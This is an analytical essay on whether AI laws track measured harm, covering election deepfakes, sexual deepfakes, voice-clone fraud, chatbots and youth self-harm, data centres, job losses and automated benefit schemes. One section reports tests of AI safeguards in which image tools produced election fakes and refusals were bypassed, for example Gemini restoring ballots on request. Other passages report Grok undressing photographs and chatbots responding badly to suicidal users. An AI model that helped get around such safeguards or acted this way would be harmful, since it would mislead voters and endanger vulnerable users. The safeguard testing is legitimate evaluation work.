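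These answers also suggest that people can support the laws without being mistaken about harm. Many people think it is wrong to fabricate a candidate's words, whether or not doing so affects the vote. A study showing that deepfakes change few votes gives them no reason to drop their support. Pollsters could measure how many supporters reason this way by asking whether they would still want to ban election deepfakes that had no effect on the result.

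### What legislators had to gain

Legislators had reasons other than public fear to back restrictions. They run for office themselves, and most of the laws protect candidates. A typical law would not cover an AI-made video that gives false voting instructions but shows no candidate. FiftyPlusOne also reports a survey in which 65 percent of campaign consultants named deepfakes among their top three concerns about AI in campaigns.

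Self-interested concern can still be reasonable, because a candidate in a small race has good reason to fear a fake that nobody has time to correct. Sponsors' speeches would be weak evidence of their motives, since a legislator who mainly wanted protection from attacks would still talk about protecting voters. Voting records would be a better test. If self-protection matters, members in competitive seats should support the laws more strongly than members in safe ones.

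The laws are also easy to pass, partly because much of the burden falls on campaigns, satirists and platforms instead of the state budget. Sponsors can copy another state's law or use Public Citizen's model bill, which saves them drafting work and may let them skip checking how common the harm is.

Legislators in both parties can vote for restrictions without upsetting their supporters. In Pew's 2024 survey, 56 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's influence on the election. In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). A gap has since opened on some questions. In AP-NORC's October figures, 76 percent of Democrats but only 54 percent of Republicans said AI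 was developing too quickly. Either party could still win the public's trust on AI, since 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither.

Democratic-run Maryland and Republican-run Louisiana enacted their election deepfake laws within weeks of each other in 2026. This bipartisan support may not last, because Republican-affiliated groups bought most of the AI ads in the midterms, which gives Republican legislators a new reason to hesitate to back such laws.

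Official state reports show much less fear of AI than the polls do. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 18 reports that state AI committees had published. Fifteen gave responsible governance as a motive, 11 economic growth and 10 better government services. The researchers scored how thoroughly each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health and education. Benefits received more attention overall, and no report mentioned any risk in agriculture.

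When the committees discussed risks, they did not favour the most frightening ones. None mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, a risk that appeared in 48 percent of the research documents used for comparison. Half the reports mentioned AI working less well for some groups than for others, compared with 17 percent of the research documents. False or misleading information appeared in 44 percent of the reports. This counts against the idea that general alarm drives all state action on AI, because this kind of bias is among the better-measured harms and the committees gave it considerable attention.

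The reports are an imperfect guide to legislators' thinking, however. Committees heard mostly from industry, government and universities. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and only three from civic groups, and companies have an incentive to stress the benefits of their products. Committee members also did not necessarily vote on deepfake bills. Vermont's task force advised in 2020 against any new state regulation specific to AI, and the state enacted its election deepfake law six years later. The technology had changed a great deal by then, which may have justified departing from that advice.

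A legislature can promote the AI industry and restrict a use of AI that most voters dislike without contradicting itself. Some members may hope that a deepfake law will make the rest of their AI policy easier to defend.

### What the alarm may cost

Simon and Altay argue that alarm over AI and elections can itself do damage by drawing attention away from other harms, leading to poor laws and reducing trust in elections. They accept that overreacting to AI may, on average, do less harm in the long run than underreacting. But they worry about what people neglect in the meantime, such as weak rules on campaign money, purges of voter rolls, pressure on journalists, and the use of fake nudes to drive women out of public life.

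*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the related claim that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group read no headlines.

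The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted readers from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave the distraction claim some support. Readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. The drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 participants. They also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

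This is good evidence about readers and weaker evidence about legislatures. A survey participant can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a committee that spends an afternoon on one bill has less time for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that the distraction argument depends on several claims, each of which may be false. One is that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, but the release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk.

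Hoes and Gilardi also counted misinformation among the present harms, so their results don't show whether deepfakes distract people from older threats to elections. Marist's figures are more direct evidence. The share of Americans who called voter suppression the biggest threat to elections rose from 16 percent in January 2020 to 24 percent in March 2026, even as warnings about AI multiplied. Public attention does not seem to have moved away from voter suppression, though partisan conflict over voting rules probably explains most of the rise.

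The same poll gives little support to the idea that fear of AI has reduced trust in elections. Confidence that state or local governments would run a fair election fell from 76 percent in October 2024 to 66 percent in March 2026. Among Democrats it fell from 88 to 72 percent, while among Republicans it rose from 67 to 70 percent. Members of both parties expected AI to mislead voters, so fear of AI can't easily explain a drop among Democrats alone, and the change of president is a likelier cause.

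There is better evidence for the claim that alarm leads to poor laws, because researchers have tested the labels that most states chose. Scott Brennen, one of the researchers behind the New York University archive of campaign AI, described an experiment in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). His team showed people ads for invented candidates in county races, with Michigan's required label, Florida's, or none. Labels lowered people's opinion of the candidate who used AI, mainly among voters of that candidate's own party and when the candidate had no party. On attack ads, a label hurt the attacker and made no difference to the person attacked. The effects were small, partly because many viewers did not notice the labels.

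A label is arguably meant to hurt a deceptive attacker. But Florida's wording tells viewers only that someone used generative AI to make the video, not that the events it shows never happened. A candidate who voluntarily put the same words on an ad with a harmless AI background might therefore lose support too. Labels can also make people doubt genuine footage. In a study by the consultants' association's foundation, described by FiftyPlusOne, researchers put AI disclaimers on both real and fake videos, and voters became much more distrustful of a video when it carried one. The consultants have an interest in showing that disclaimers backfire, but Brennen's results point the same way.

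Voters did not get quite the rule they wanted either. Brennen's participants could favour labels on all AI ads, labels only on deceptive ones, or a ban on deceptive ones. They gave the least support to labelling only deceptive ads, the rule most of the states had chosen. Labels also give campaigns a reason to break the rules, since a candidate who labels an ad loses a little support and can avoid that loss by leaving the label off, as long as nobody notices.

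## How laws on other AI harms compare with the evidence of harm

The harm from election deepfakes may be unusually hard to measure, because nobody can see how a voter would otherwise have voted. Other AI harms leave clearer evidence, such as fraud complaints, illegal files, electricity bills and debt notices. If law follows perceived harm, it should have done so for these harms too. A reliable count of AI incidents would make them easy to compare. Two organisations try to keep one, but they rely on news reports, so their counts partly reflect what the press covers.

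### How the incident databases count

An incident database collects reported cases of AI harm. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains how each one works.

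Contributors to the AI Incident Database send in reports, mostly news articles they happened to read, and editors decide which ones describe a distinct incident. By spring 2026 the editors had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, and had recorded 1,460 incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns against using the number of articles attached to an incident as a measure of press attention, because one prolific contributor often supplies most of them.

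According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and passes on those that mention AI. Language models then sort each event into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly occur) and unrelated news. The monitor collects articles on an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate entry. The OECD acknowledges that its entries are probably only a subset of all incidents.

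Mengesha and colleagues looked for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one incident remained for 2024 and three for 2025, so most of the increase in entries came from more writing about the subject.

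Some harms are also far more likely to reach a database than others. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise AI as a cause, keep a record and tell someone who will publicise it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as relevant. Suppose each of these six steps lets through 80 percent of cases of abusive chatbot messages, but only 40 percent of cases in which a lender rejects someone because of a faulty credit score. The database would record 26 percent of the chatbot cases and 0.4 percent of the credit cases. If the two harms were equally common, it would show 64 times as many chatbot cases.

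The databases cover gradual harms worst of all. They define an incident as a single event, which excludes damage that builds up over months, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives emotional dependence on a chatbot as an example. Companies' own reporting does little to fill the gap. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged the two databases with a third and examined 1,901 incidents for which the companies involved had filed financial reports both before and after. The companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of these incidents themselves.

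Public attention can therefore raise the incident count even when the harm hasn't changed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that the bias may reverse over time, as AI failures become too ordinary to make the news. The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* reports that the number of incidents is rising while their share of all AI news events stays stable. This pattern would appear if harm were growing in step with the use of AI, but also if reporters were writing more about AI.

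Dividing incident counts by use helps where someone measures use. American regulators require companies to report crashes of self-driving vehicles, and the reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 reports per million miles. The raw count alone would suggest that the cars were becoming more dangerous.

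### What two overlapping lists can reveal

Comparing two overlapping lists, a method biologists use to count fish, gives a sound estimate of the cases both missed only if the lists draw on different sources. Suppose 1,000 people have suffered some harm, and list A contains 100 of them and list B contains 120. If the compilers searched independently, about 12 people will appear on both lists, and the estimate will be 100 × 120 ÷ 12 = 1,000, the correct total.

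Now suppose that newspapers covered only 200 of the 1,000 cases and both compilers work from newspapers. List A has half of the covered cases and list B has 60 percent, so the lists are as long as before, but about 60 people now appear on both.

| | Independent lists | Lists drawn from the same press |
|---|---|---|
| True number of cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| On list A | 100 | 100 |
| On list B | 120 | 120 |
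| On both lists | 12 | 60 |
| Estimated total (A × B ÷ both) | 1,000 | 200 |
| Estimated number that both missed | 792 | 40 |
| Number that both really missed | 792 | 840 |

In the right-hand column, the calculation correctly estimates the number of cases in the newspapers, but it leaves out the 800 cases that no reporter covered because they could not have appeared on either list. Unrecognised duplicates make the estimate too high. If researchers fail to match 20 of the 60 shared cases because the two lists describe them differently, the estimate rises from 200 to 300.

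Researchers use refined versions of this method where sources differ enough. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that existing records contain about 62 to 81 percent of migrant deaths on that crossing. Doing the same for AI would require a list that did not depend on journalists, such as one made from court files, hospital records or complaints to a regulator. Such a list exists for some of the harms below.

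### Sexual deepfakes

The best counts of sexual deepfakes concern children, because American companies must report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected to AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. A May 2026 version of the page gives 1.5 million for 2025 because it includes 1.1 million reports from Amazon's AI services, which NCMEC says contained no information anyone could act on.

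Even the lower figure is a poor measure of how many images people made. In about half of the 400,000 reports, nobody could tell how AI had been involved. About 12,000 concerned abuse images that companies had found in their training data. The counts by NCMEC's own staff are more informative. They identified more than 158,000 AI-made images and videos in reports from 2023 to 2025, while the companies that sent the reports had flagged about 11,000. They also identified more than 275 children as direct victims in 2024 and 2025.

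The growth rate depends heavily on what one counts. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds such material and has it removed. In 2025, the number of AI-made images and videos it found rose 14 percent to 8,029 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Reports containing such material rose 154 percent, from 193 to 491 (*Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026). Videos alone rose 26,362 percent to 3,440 (*AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels*, 2026), which implies the IWF found only 13 the year before. If the total of 8,029 includes those videos, the number of still images fell by about a third. Videos are arguably worse than stills, so the alarm has a basis, but a reader who saw only the largest percentage would badly misjudge the change.

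There is no official count of adults targeted by sexual deepfakes. In a 2024 survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, led by Rebecca Umbach, 2.2 percent said somebody had made or shared a sexual deepfake of them. That would be millions of people, although some victims never find out and some respondents may have been guessing.

Press attention came in bursts, as when fake nudes of Taylor Swift reached tens of millions of viewers in January 2024. By then, several schools had discovered that boys were making such images of classmates. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act that year, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026), and the House passed it 409 to 2 in April 2025. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The law immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether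 real or synthetic, according to the IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* (2026). Almost every state already had criminal laws on the subject.

A year later, platforms also had to start removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. consumer protection agency, opened a complaint website the same day (FTC, 2026). It soon sent warnings to 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs. Each violation can cost a company up to $53,088, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026).

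Shortly before those duties began, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a scandal by editing photographs on request to undress people, including children. Techdirt reports that police arrested several users and that victims sued xAI. Minnesota then banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban. Techdirt has no sympathy for xAI but considers the ban hopelessly broad, which suggests that legislators can write a poor law even about a well-documented harm.

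### Fraud with cloned voices

In 2025 the FBI counted AI-related fraud for the first time. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Those losses were a little over 4 percent of the roughly $20 billion the report lists by type of crime. Americans aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-related losses, an average of about $112,000 per complaint.

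The best-known voice-cloning fraud is the fake distress call, in which a criminal clones a relative's voice and uses it to beg for bail or ransom money. In June 2023 an Arizona mother told a Senate subcommittee about a call in which she thought she heard her kidnapped daughter. The FBI puts losses from distress scams in 2025 at just over $5 million. Victims of investment scams that mentioned AI lost $632 million. The investment scams use AI-written conversations, fake celebrity endorsements and sometimes cloned voices, so the total for voice cloning exceeds $5 million by an unknown amount.

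All of these figures are too low. The FBI notes that victims often don't know a scammer used AI, and most victims never complain to anyone official. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which about 4.8 percent of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organisation. Multiplying the FBI's dollar losses by 20 to correct for this would overstate the total, because people who lose their savings are more likely to complain than people who lose $50.

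Fraud was already a crime, so legislators had little to prohibit. The FCC's robocall ruling also covers fraudulent calls, but it followed the fake Biden call rather than a surge in fraud. In March 2024 Tennessee gave people rights over imitations of their voices, mainly at the request of the music industry. A federal bill against unauthorised AI replicas, the NO FAKES Act, cleared a Senate committee in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Judiciary Committee Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). The threat of a lawsuit over someone's likeness is unlikely to deter criminals who are already willing to risk a fraud conviction.

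A more promising change would target the companies that carry the scams. In September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to extend its rule against impersonating governments and businesses, because platforms' ad-targeting systems may help the scams spread, according to Newsroom America. The agency had not yet proposed a rule. This slow, technical work addresses the $632 million more directly than any law legislators have passed about voices.

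### Chatbots and young users' self-harm

Nobody has measured how many young people have harmed themselves because of a chatbot. The databases contain a handful of individual cases, mostly based on families' allegations in lawsuits. The best related figure comes from OpenAI, which said in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that was more than a million people of all ages worldwide. The figure doesn't measure how much of this distress the chatbot caused.

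To estimate how often chatbots respond badly, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that this 0.15 percent figure applied to all American chatbot users throughout 2024 and 2025, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI had published test results suggesting that its models gave undesirable answers in about 60 percent of such conversations until July 2025, then 20 percent, then 8 percent. Combining the two gives 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, an increase of two thirds even though the rate of bad responses fell.

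These totals are probably too high. OpenAI tested its models on conversations chosen because they were challenging, and a model that fails 60 percent of hard cases will fail a smaller share of ordinary ones. But other chatbots may behave worse than OpenAI's, particularly the companion apps that imitate a friend or partner and are popular with teenagers. The researchers put only a 59 percent weight on their conclusion that the risk per conversation was falling while use grew.

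Attention to companion chatbots grew out of individual deaths. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy sued Character.AI, a companion app, over his suicide, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over their son's. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and must refer them to crisis services. When they know a user is a minor, they must tell the user at least every three hours to take a break and remind them that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue.

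OpenAI published its 0.15 percent figure two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243, so the legislature had acted on a few terrible cases without an estimate of how common the problem was. The figure suggested that legislators had been right to suspect that a very large number of vulnerable people were confiding in chatbots, though it doesn't show whether the law's remedies work. SB 243 will also produce evidence, which most election deepfake laws do not. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services.

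### Data centres' electricity and water

Data centres' consumption of electricity and water is the best-measured quantity, because utilities meter it. American data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the national total, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study for Congress. They also consumed about 66 billion litres of water directly, mostly for cooling, and far more indirectly through the power stations that supply them. In Ireland, data centres used 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024, according to official statistics.

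These figures are amounts used, and most of what data centres did in 2023 was computing other than AI. There is no national measure of the harm caused by AI's share, but there are partial estimates. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves 13 states and the District of Columbia, estimated that demand from data centres, including forecast demand, added about $9.3 billion to the 2025–26 cost of reserving enough generating capacity. Customers pay that cost, although part of it is a gain to the owners of power stations. Water use matters mainly where water is scarce, so a national total in litres is a poor measure of the damage.

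Allaham and colleagues found that the international press gave the subject little space in its coverage of AI harms. Local attention was much greater, because residents can see a data centre and read their electricity bills. The European Union acted early, ordering larger data centres in 2023 to report their energy and water use. In June 2025 Texas gave its grid operator power to cut off large new users in an emergency, and Oregon required utilities to charge data centres separately so that households would not subsidise them.

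By contrast, more than 30 other states offered data centres tax breaks. California's legislature passed a bill requiring data centres to report their water use, but Newsom vetoed it within days of signing the chatbot law. The bill would have provided data on water use at little cost to the state, without restricting anything.

### Job losses attributed to AI

No American agency publishes a count of jobs lost to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, found that employers attributed about 55,000 of roughly 1.2 million planned job cuts in 2025 to AI, up from fewer than 17,000 in the previous two years combined. These figures can be too high, because employers may blame AI for cuts caused by falling sales, which sound worse to investors. They can also be too low, because they leave out firms that stop hiring junior staff because of AI but announce no layoffs.

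Economists have looked for AI's effect on employment in payroll data. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reported in August 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Two months later, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and Brookings found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole. Both findings can be true, because young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. But higher interest rates affected some of the same occupations at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the fall AI caused.

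AP-NORC's October poll suggests that public attention to AI job losses is very high, but that attention has produced little law. In March 2025 New York began asking employers, on the form they file before mass layoffs, whether automation was a cause. In the early months no employer said yes. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make companies report layoffs caused by AI. Both measures would count job losses without preventing them. That is a sensible response to poor data, but legislators restricted election deepfakes without waiting for good data.

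### Automated decisions about benefits

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded repayments from welfare recipients under an automated scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software took a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half, the software treated them as having hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. The government then demanded money back unless they could find old payslips to disprove it.

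When Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement over the Robodebt scheme, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The scheme's arithmetic was far simpler than anything most people would call AI, but the AI Incident Database includes it as a single incident. It gives the same count to a case in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die.

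In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud and often demanded all the money back over small errors. A self-learning model helped choose whom to investigate and treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, but no one has measured how many of them the model singled out. Much of the harm came from a harsh law, officials who enforced it without mercy and courts that long upheld it, so better software would have prevented only some of it.

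The Dutch cabinet eventually resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the government set up a compensation scheme, a public register of official algorithms and a unit to supervise them. The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, classes systems that decide eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. However, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems.

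Australia paid refunds and compensation, and agreed to a further A$475 million settlement in 2025. The royal commission also recommended a general legal framework for automated government decisions. The government accepted the idea and consulted on it, but the first related duty to take effect is modest. From 10 December 2026, seven years after the government abandoned Robodebt, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies.

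### Seven harms side by side

The table puts these six harms beside election deepfakes. The counts are in different units and cover different years.

| Harm | Newest count | What drew attention | Law that followed | What the law followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | Votes changed: not measured. Deceptive cases in WIRED's 2024 list: 39 | Forecasts for 2024; the New Hampshire robocall | 33 states, most of them from 2024 | Attention |
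| Sexual deepfakes | 158,000 AI-made child abuse files, 2023–25 (NCMEC). Adult victims: no official count | School cases; Taylor Swift images; Grok | Most states; TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | Both |
| Cloned-voice fraud | Over $5 million in distress scams; $893 million in all AI-related complaints, 2025 (FBI) | Fake kidnapping calls | Existing fraud law; robocall ruling, 2024; no new federal fraud statute | Mostly neither |
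| Chatbots and self-harm | Injuries caused: not measured | Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths | California's SB 243, October 2025 | Attention, ahead of the count |
| Data centres | 176 TWh and 66 billion litres in the US, 2023. Harm from AI's share: not measured | Local disputes over bills and water | EU reporting rule, 2023; Texas and Oregon, 2025; many tax breaks | Local costs, in a few places |
| Job losses | No official count; about 55,000 announced US cuts, 2025 | Constant coverage; high public concern | A question on New York's layoff form, 2025 | Neither |
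| Automated benefit decisions | 433,000 Australians; over 40,000 Dutch parents | Court cases, inquiries, a cabinet's resignation | Compensation; Dutch oversight; AI Act, 2024 | Counted harm, slowly |

This table cannot support a correlation, because abuse files, dollars and wrongly indebted families have no common unit, and attention has no common measure either. The seven cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot represent AI harms in general. The last column is a judgement about timing and content, and readers could reasonably disagree with some rows.

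The table shows that neither attention, as with job losses, nor counted harm, as with AI-related investment fraud, is enough to produce new law. The hypothesis that law follows perceived harm fits election deepfakes and chatbots best, but later figures made the worry about chatbots look better founded, while postmortems of the 2024 elections made the worry about deepfakes look exaggerated.

The absence of a new law does not always mean neglect. Fraud was already illegal, and so was Robodebt, which ended because the government could not defend it in court. Robodebt's victims had no way to enforce the law before the notices went out. Many victims of sexual deepfakes, by contrast, had no legal remedy until legislators created one. Counting new statutes therefore makes legislators look more responsive to new harms than to old harms committed with new tools.

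The burden a law would impose probably explains some of the rest. A ban on sexual deepfakes has almost no respectable opponents, and an election deepfake law mainly burdens campaigns and platforms. Limits on layoffs would burden every large employer, and limits on data centres could drive investment to neighbouring states. This explanation fits the table well, but with only seven cases, several others probably would too.

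### Do attention and harm travel together?

Defenders of legislators can reply that press attention is a decent guide to harm, because both come from the same events. When classmates share a fake nude of a girl, the incident produces a victim, a possible complaint and a news story. On this view, legislators who follow the headlines will usually address real harm. Sexual deepfakes and the benefits scandals support the reply, since in each case the press described a harm that official counts later confirmed. The exposure figure that followed California's chatbot law also supports it in part.

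Incident databases cannot show whether laws track harm, because they are compiled from news stories and their counts will rise and fall with media attention even if harm does not. If laws also respond to attention, they could match the counts without matching the harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the entries in the OECD's incident monitor into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. That is useful for studying the press, but a theme's share can fall while the number of people harmed rises.

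The FBI's complaint data are the best available measure of AI fraud that doesn't depend on journalists. They suggest that the public was right to worry about fraud but focused on the wrong type. Distress calls that imitate a relative's voice became the best-known form of AI fraud, but investment scams that mentioned AI cost victims more than 100 times as much. Under-reporting is unlikely to explain the difference, because victims would have to report less than a hundredth as large a share of their losses from distress calls as from investment scams. Distress calls may still deserve some extra weight, because dollar losses don't include the suffering of a parent who hears what sounds like their child screaming.

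Robodebt poses a different difficulty for the reply. Australian newspapers covered the false debts prominently from the start of 2017, within months of the scheme's full launch, and a Senate committee held an inquiry that year. Attention came soon after the harm began, consistent with the reply, but the government kept sending notices until November 2019.

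## When low measured harm is a poor guide to risk

Robodebt sent its victims letters, so anyone who looked could count the false debts. Other dangers leave much less to count, and a lack of measured harm doesn't always mean the risk is low. Precautions may have limited the harm, too few cases may have occurred to reveal it, or it may be so rare and severe that the first measurement comes after a disaster. Defenders of early AI laws rely on all of these arguments. They are good arguments, but people could also use any of them to justify a law against a danger that does not exist.

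### Did preparation keep 2024 quiet?

The prevention paradox is that when a precaution succeeds, no harm occurs to show that it was needed. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the phrase differently, for measures that help a population a great deal but each person very little.) By this reasoning, AI may have done little harm in the 2024 elections because platforms, officials and AI companies were prepared.

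The usual comparison is the year-2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so 2000 would look the same as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on finding and fixing these dates. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued since about whether the repairs prevented failures or consultants had exaggerated the danger.

Italy and South Korea prepared late for the Y2K bug and spent much less, yet they also had few problems. This is one reason the economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. Defenders of the effort reply that latecomers relied less on old custom-written software and benefited from corrections suppliers had already made for other customers. Companies also had direct evidence of the danger. Engineers could set a test machine's clock forward and watch a program fail,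 so companies knew which faults they had removed. A fault that was missed at a Sheffield laboratory led to wrong Down's syndrome risk estimates for more than 150 pregnant women.

For election deepfakes, the closest thing to a record of removed faults is OpenAI's estimate that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Harris, Vance, Biden and Walz in the month before the 2024 vote. ChatGPT refused to depict any real person, so a request for Tim Walz on a tractor counted the same as one for him taking a bribe. One person could also add a dozen refusals by rewording a request. More than 200 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the total is roughly one refusal per thousand weekly users over the month.

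People whose requests were refused had alternatives. Grok had been making pictures of politicians with few restrictions since August 2024, and anyone with a good home computer could run an image model with none. If refusals were all that prevented a flood of fakes, the fakes should have come from those tools instead. Tuquero's simpler explanation is that prominent people did not need AI to spread false claims. Trump repeatedly claimed that illegal immigrants were coming into the country to vote, and by October more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizens voting, although such cases are extremely rare.

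The companies prepared more visibly for the 2026 midterms. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened an Election Operations Center to run until all votes were counted. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes new invisible watermarks, a ban on political ads, and cartoon-style pictures in place of realistic ones when users ask for scenes of election interference. Anthropic, whose models do not generate images, also set out its safeguards. Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, called this an old playbook, and Facebook had opened an election war room in 2018.

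Preparation was uneven, though. In June, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found no updated plan from Microsoft, nothing from Meta about safeguards in its own AI models, and no clear election policy at xAI. Public officials were not well placed to fill the gaps. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that researchers who met days before the vote concluded that election officials need more money, expertise and coordination to deal with AI.

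### Testing the safeguards

The Brennan Center for Justice, a US legal research and advocacy group, tested the precautions directly between February and August 2026. Drawing on posts by real election deniers, the testers presented six chatbots with false claims about rigged voting machines and mass fraud. All six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though they made some factual slips (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

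Every image, video and audio tool the researchers tried, however, produced convincing fakes, including scenes of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and an invented raid on a voter registration drive. When the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were real, most answered wrongly, sometimes about images they had generated themselves. Some refusals were easy to get around. The video tool Runway replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, but Google's Gemini put them back on request.

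In a second round in October, Gemini no longer added a visible watermark, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. ChatGPT had improved and now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons.

These tests weaken the claim that safeguards kept elections quiet. If ordinary users could get convincing fakes from every image tool on the list, the tools' own safeguards cannot have prevented much in 2026. The tests are weaker evidence about 2024, when the tools and the rules were different. They also don't cover later precautions, such as platforms removing posts or officials correcting them. In Utah, Lieutenant Governor Deirdre Henderson publicly warned voters about an AI-made image of false results posted before polls closed, according to Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year,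 report warns* (2025).

We would expect little measured harm from AI in an election whether precautions worked or the danger was small, so we can't tell which was the case from low harm alone. The table lists other evidence that could distinguish the two.

| Evidence | Suggests prevention if | Suggests a false alarm if | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools or places with weak precautions | They produced more fakes and more damage | They were as quiet as the others | Loosely restricted tools existed in 2024, and recorded fakes stayed few |
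| Blocked attempts | Investigators can describe the plot and its target | Most were jokes or curiosity | Nobody has published a breakdown of OpenAI's 250,000 refusals by purpose |
| What blocked users did next | They gave up | They used another tool or made a cheap fake | Unknown |
| Tests of safeguards | Tools refuse, and workarounds are hard | Tools comply, yet few people misuse them | Text safeguards held in 2026, and image safeguards did not |
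| Fakes that got through | They moved voters | They did little | Effects mostly unmeasured |

*Moderating Text-to-Image Content*, from Princeton's school of public affairs, describes a study in which researchers turned news headlines about the 2024 candidates into prompts for three image generators. They did this over 18 weeks, from the last three months of the campaign to the month after it. A record like that shows when each company tightened or loosened its rules. Comparing it with dated counts of fakes could show whether fakes increased when a tool became more permissive.

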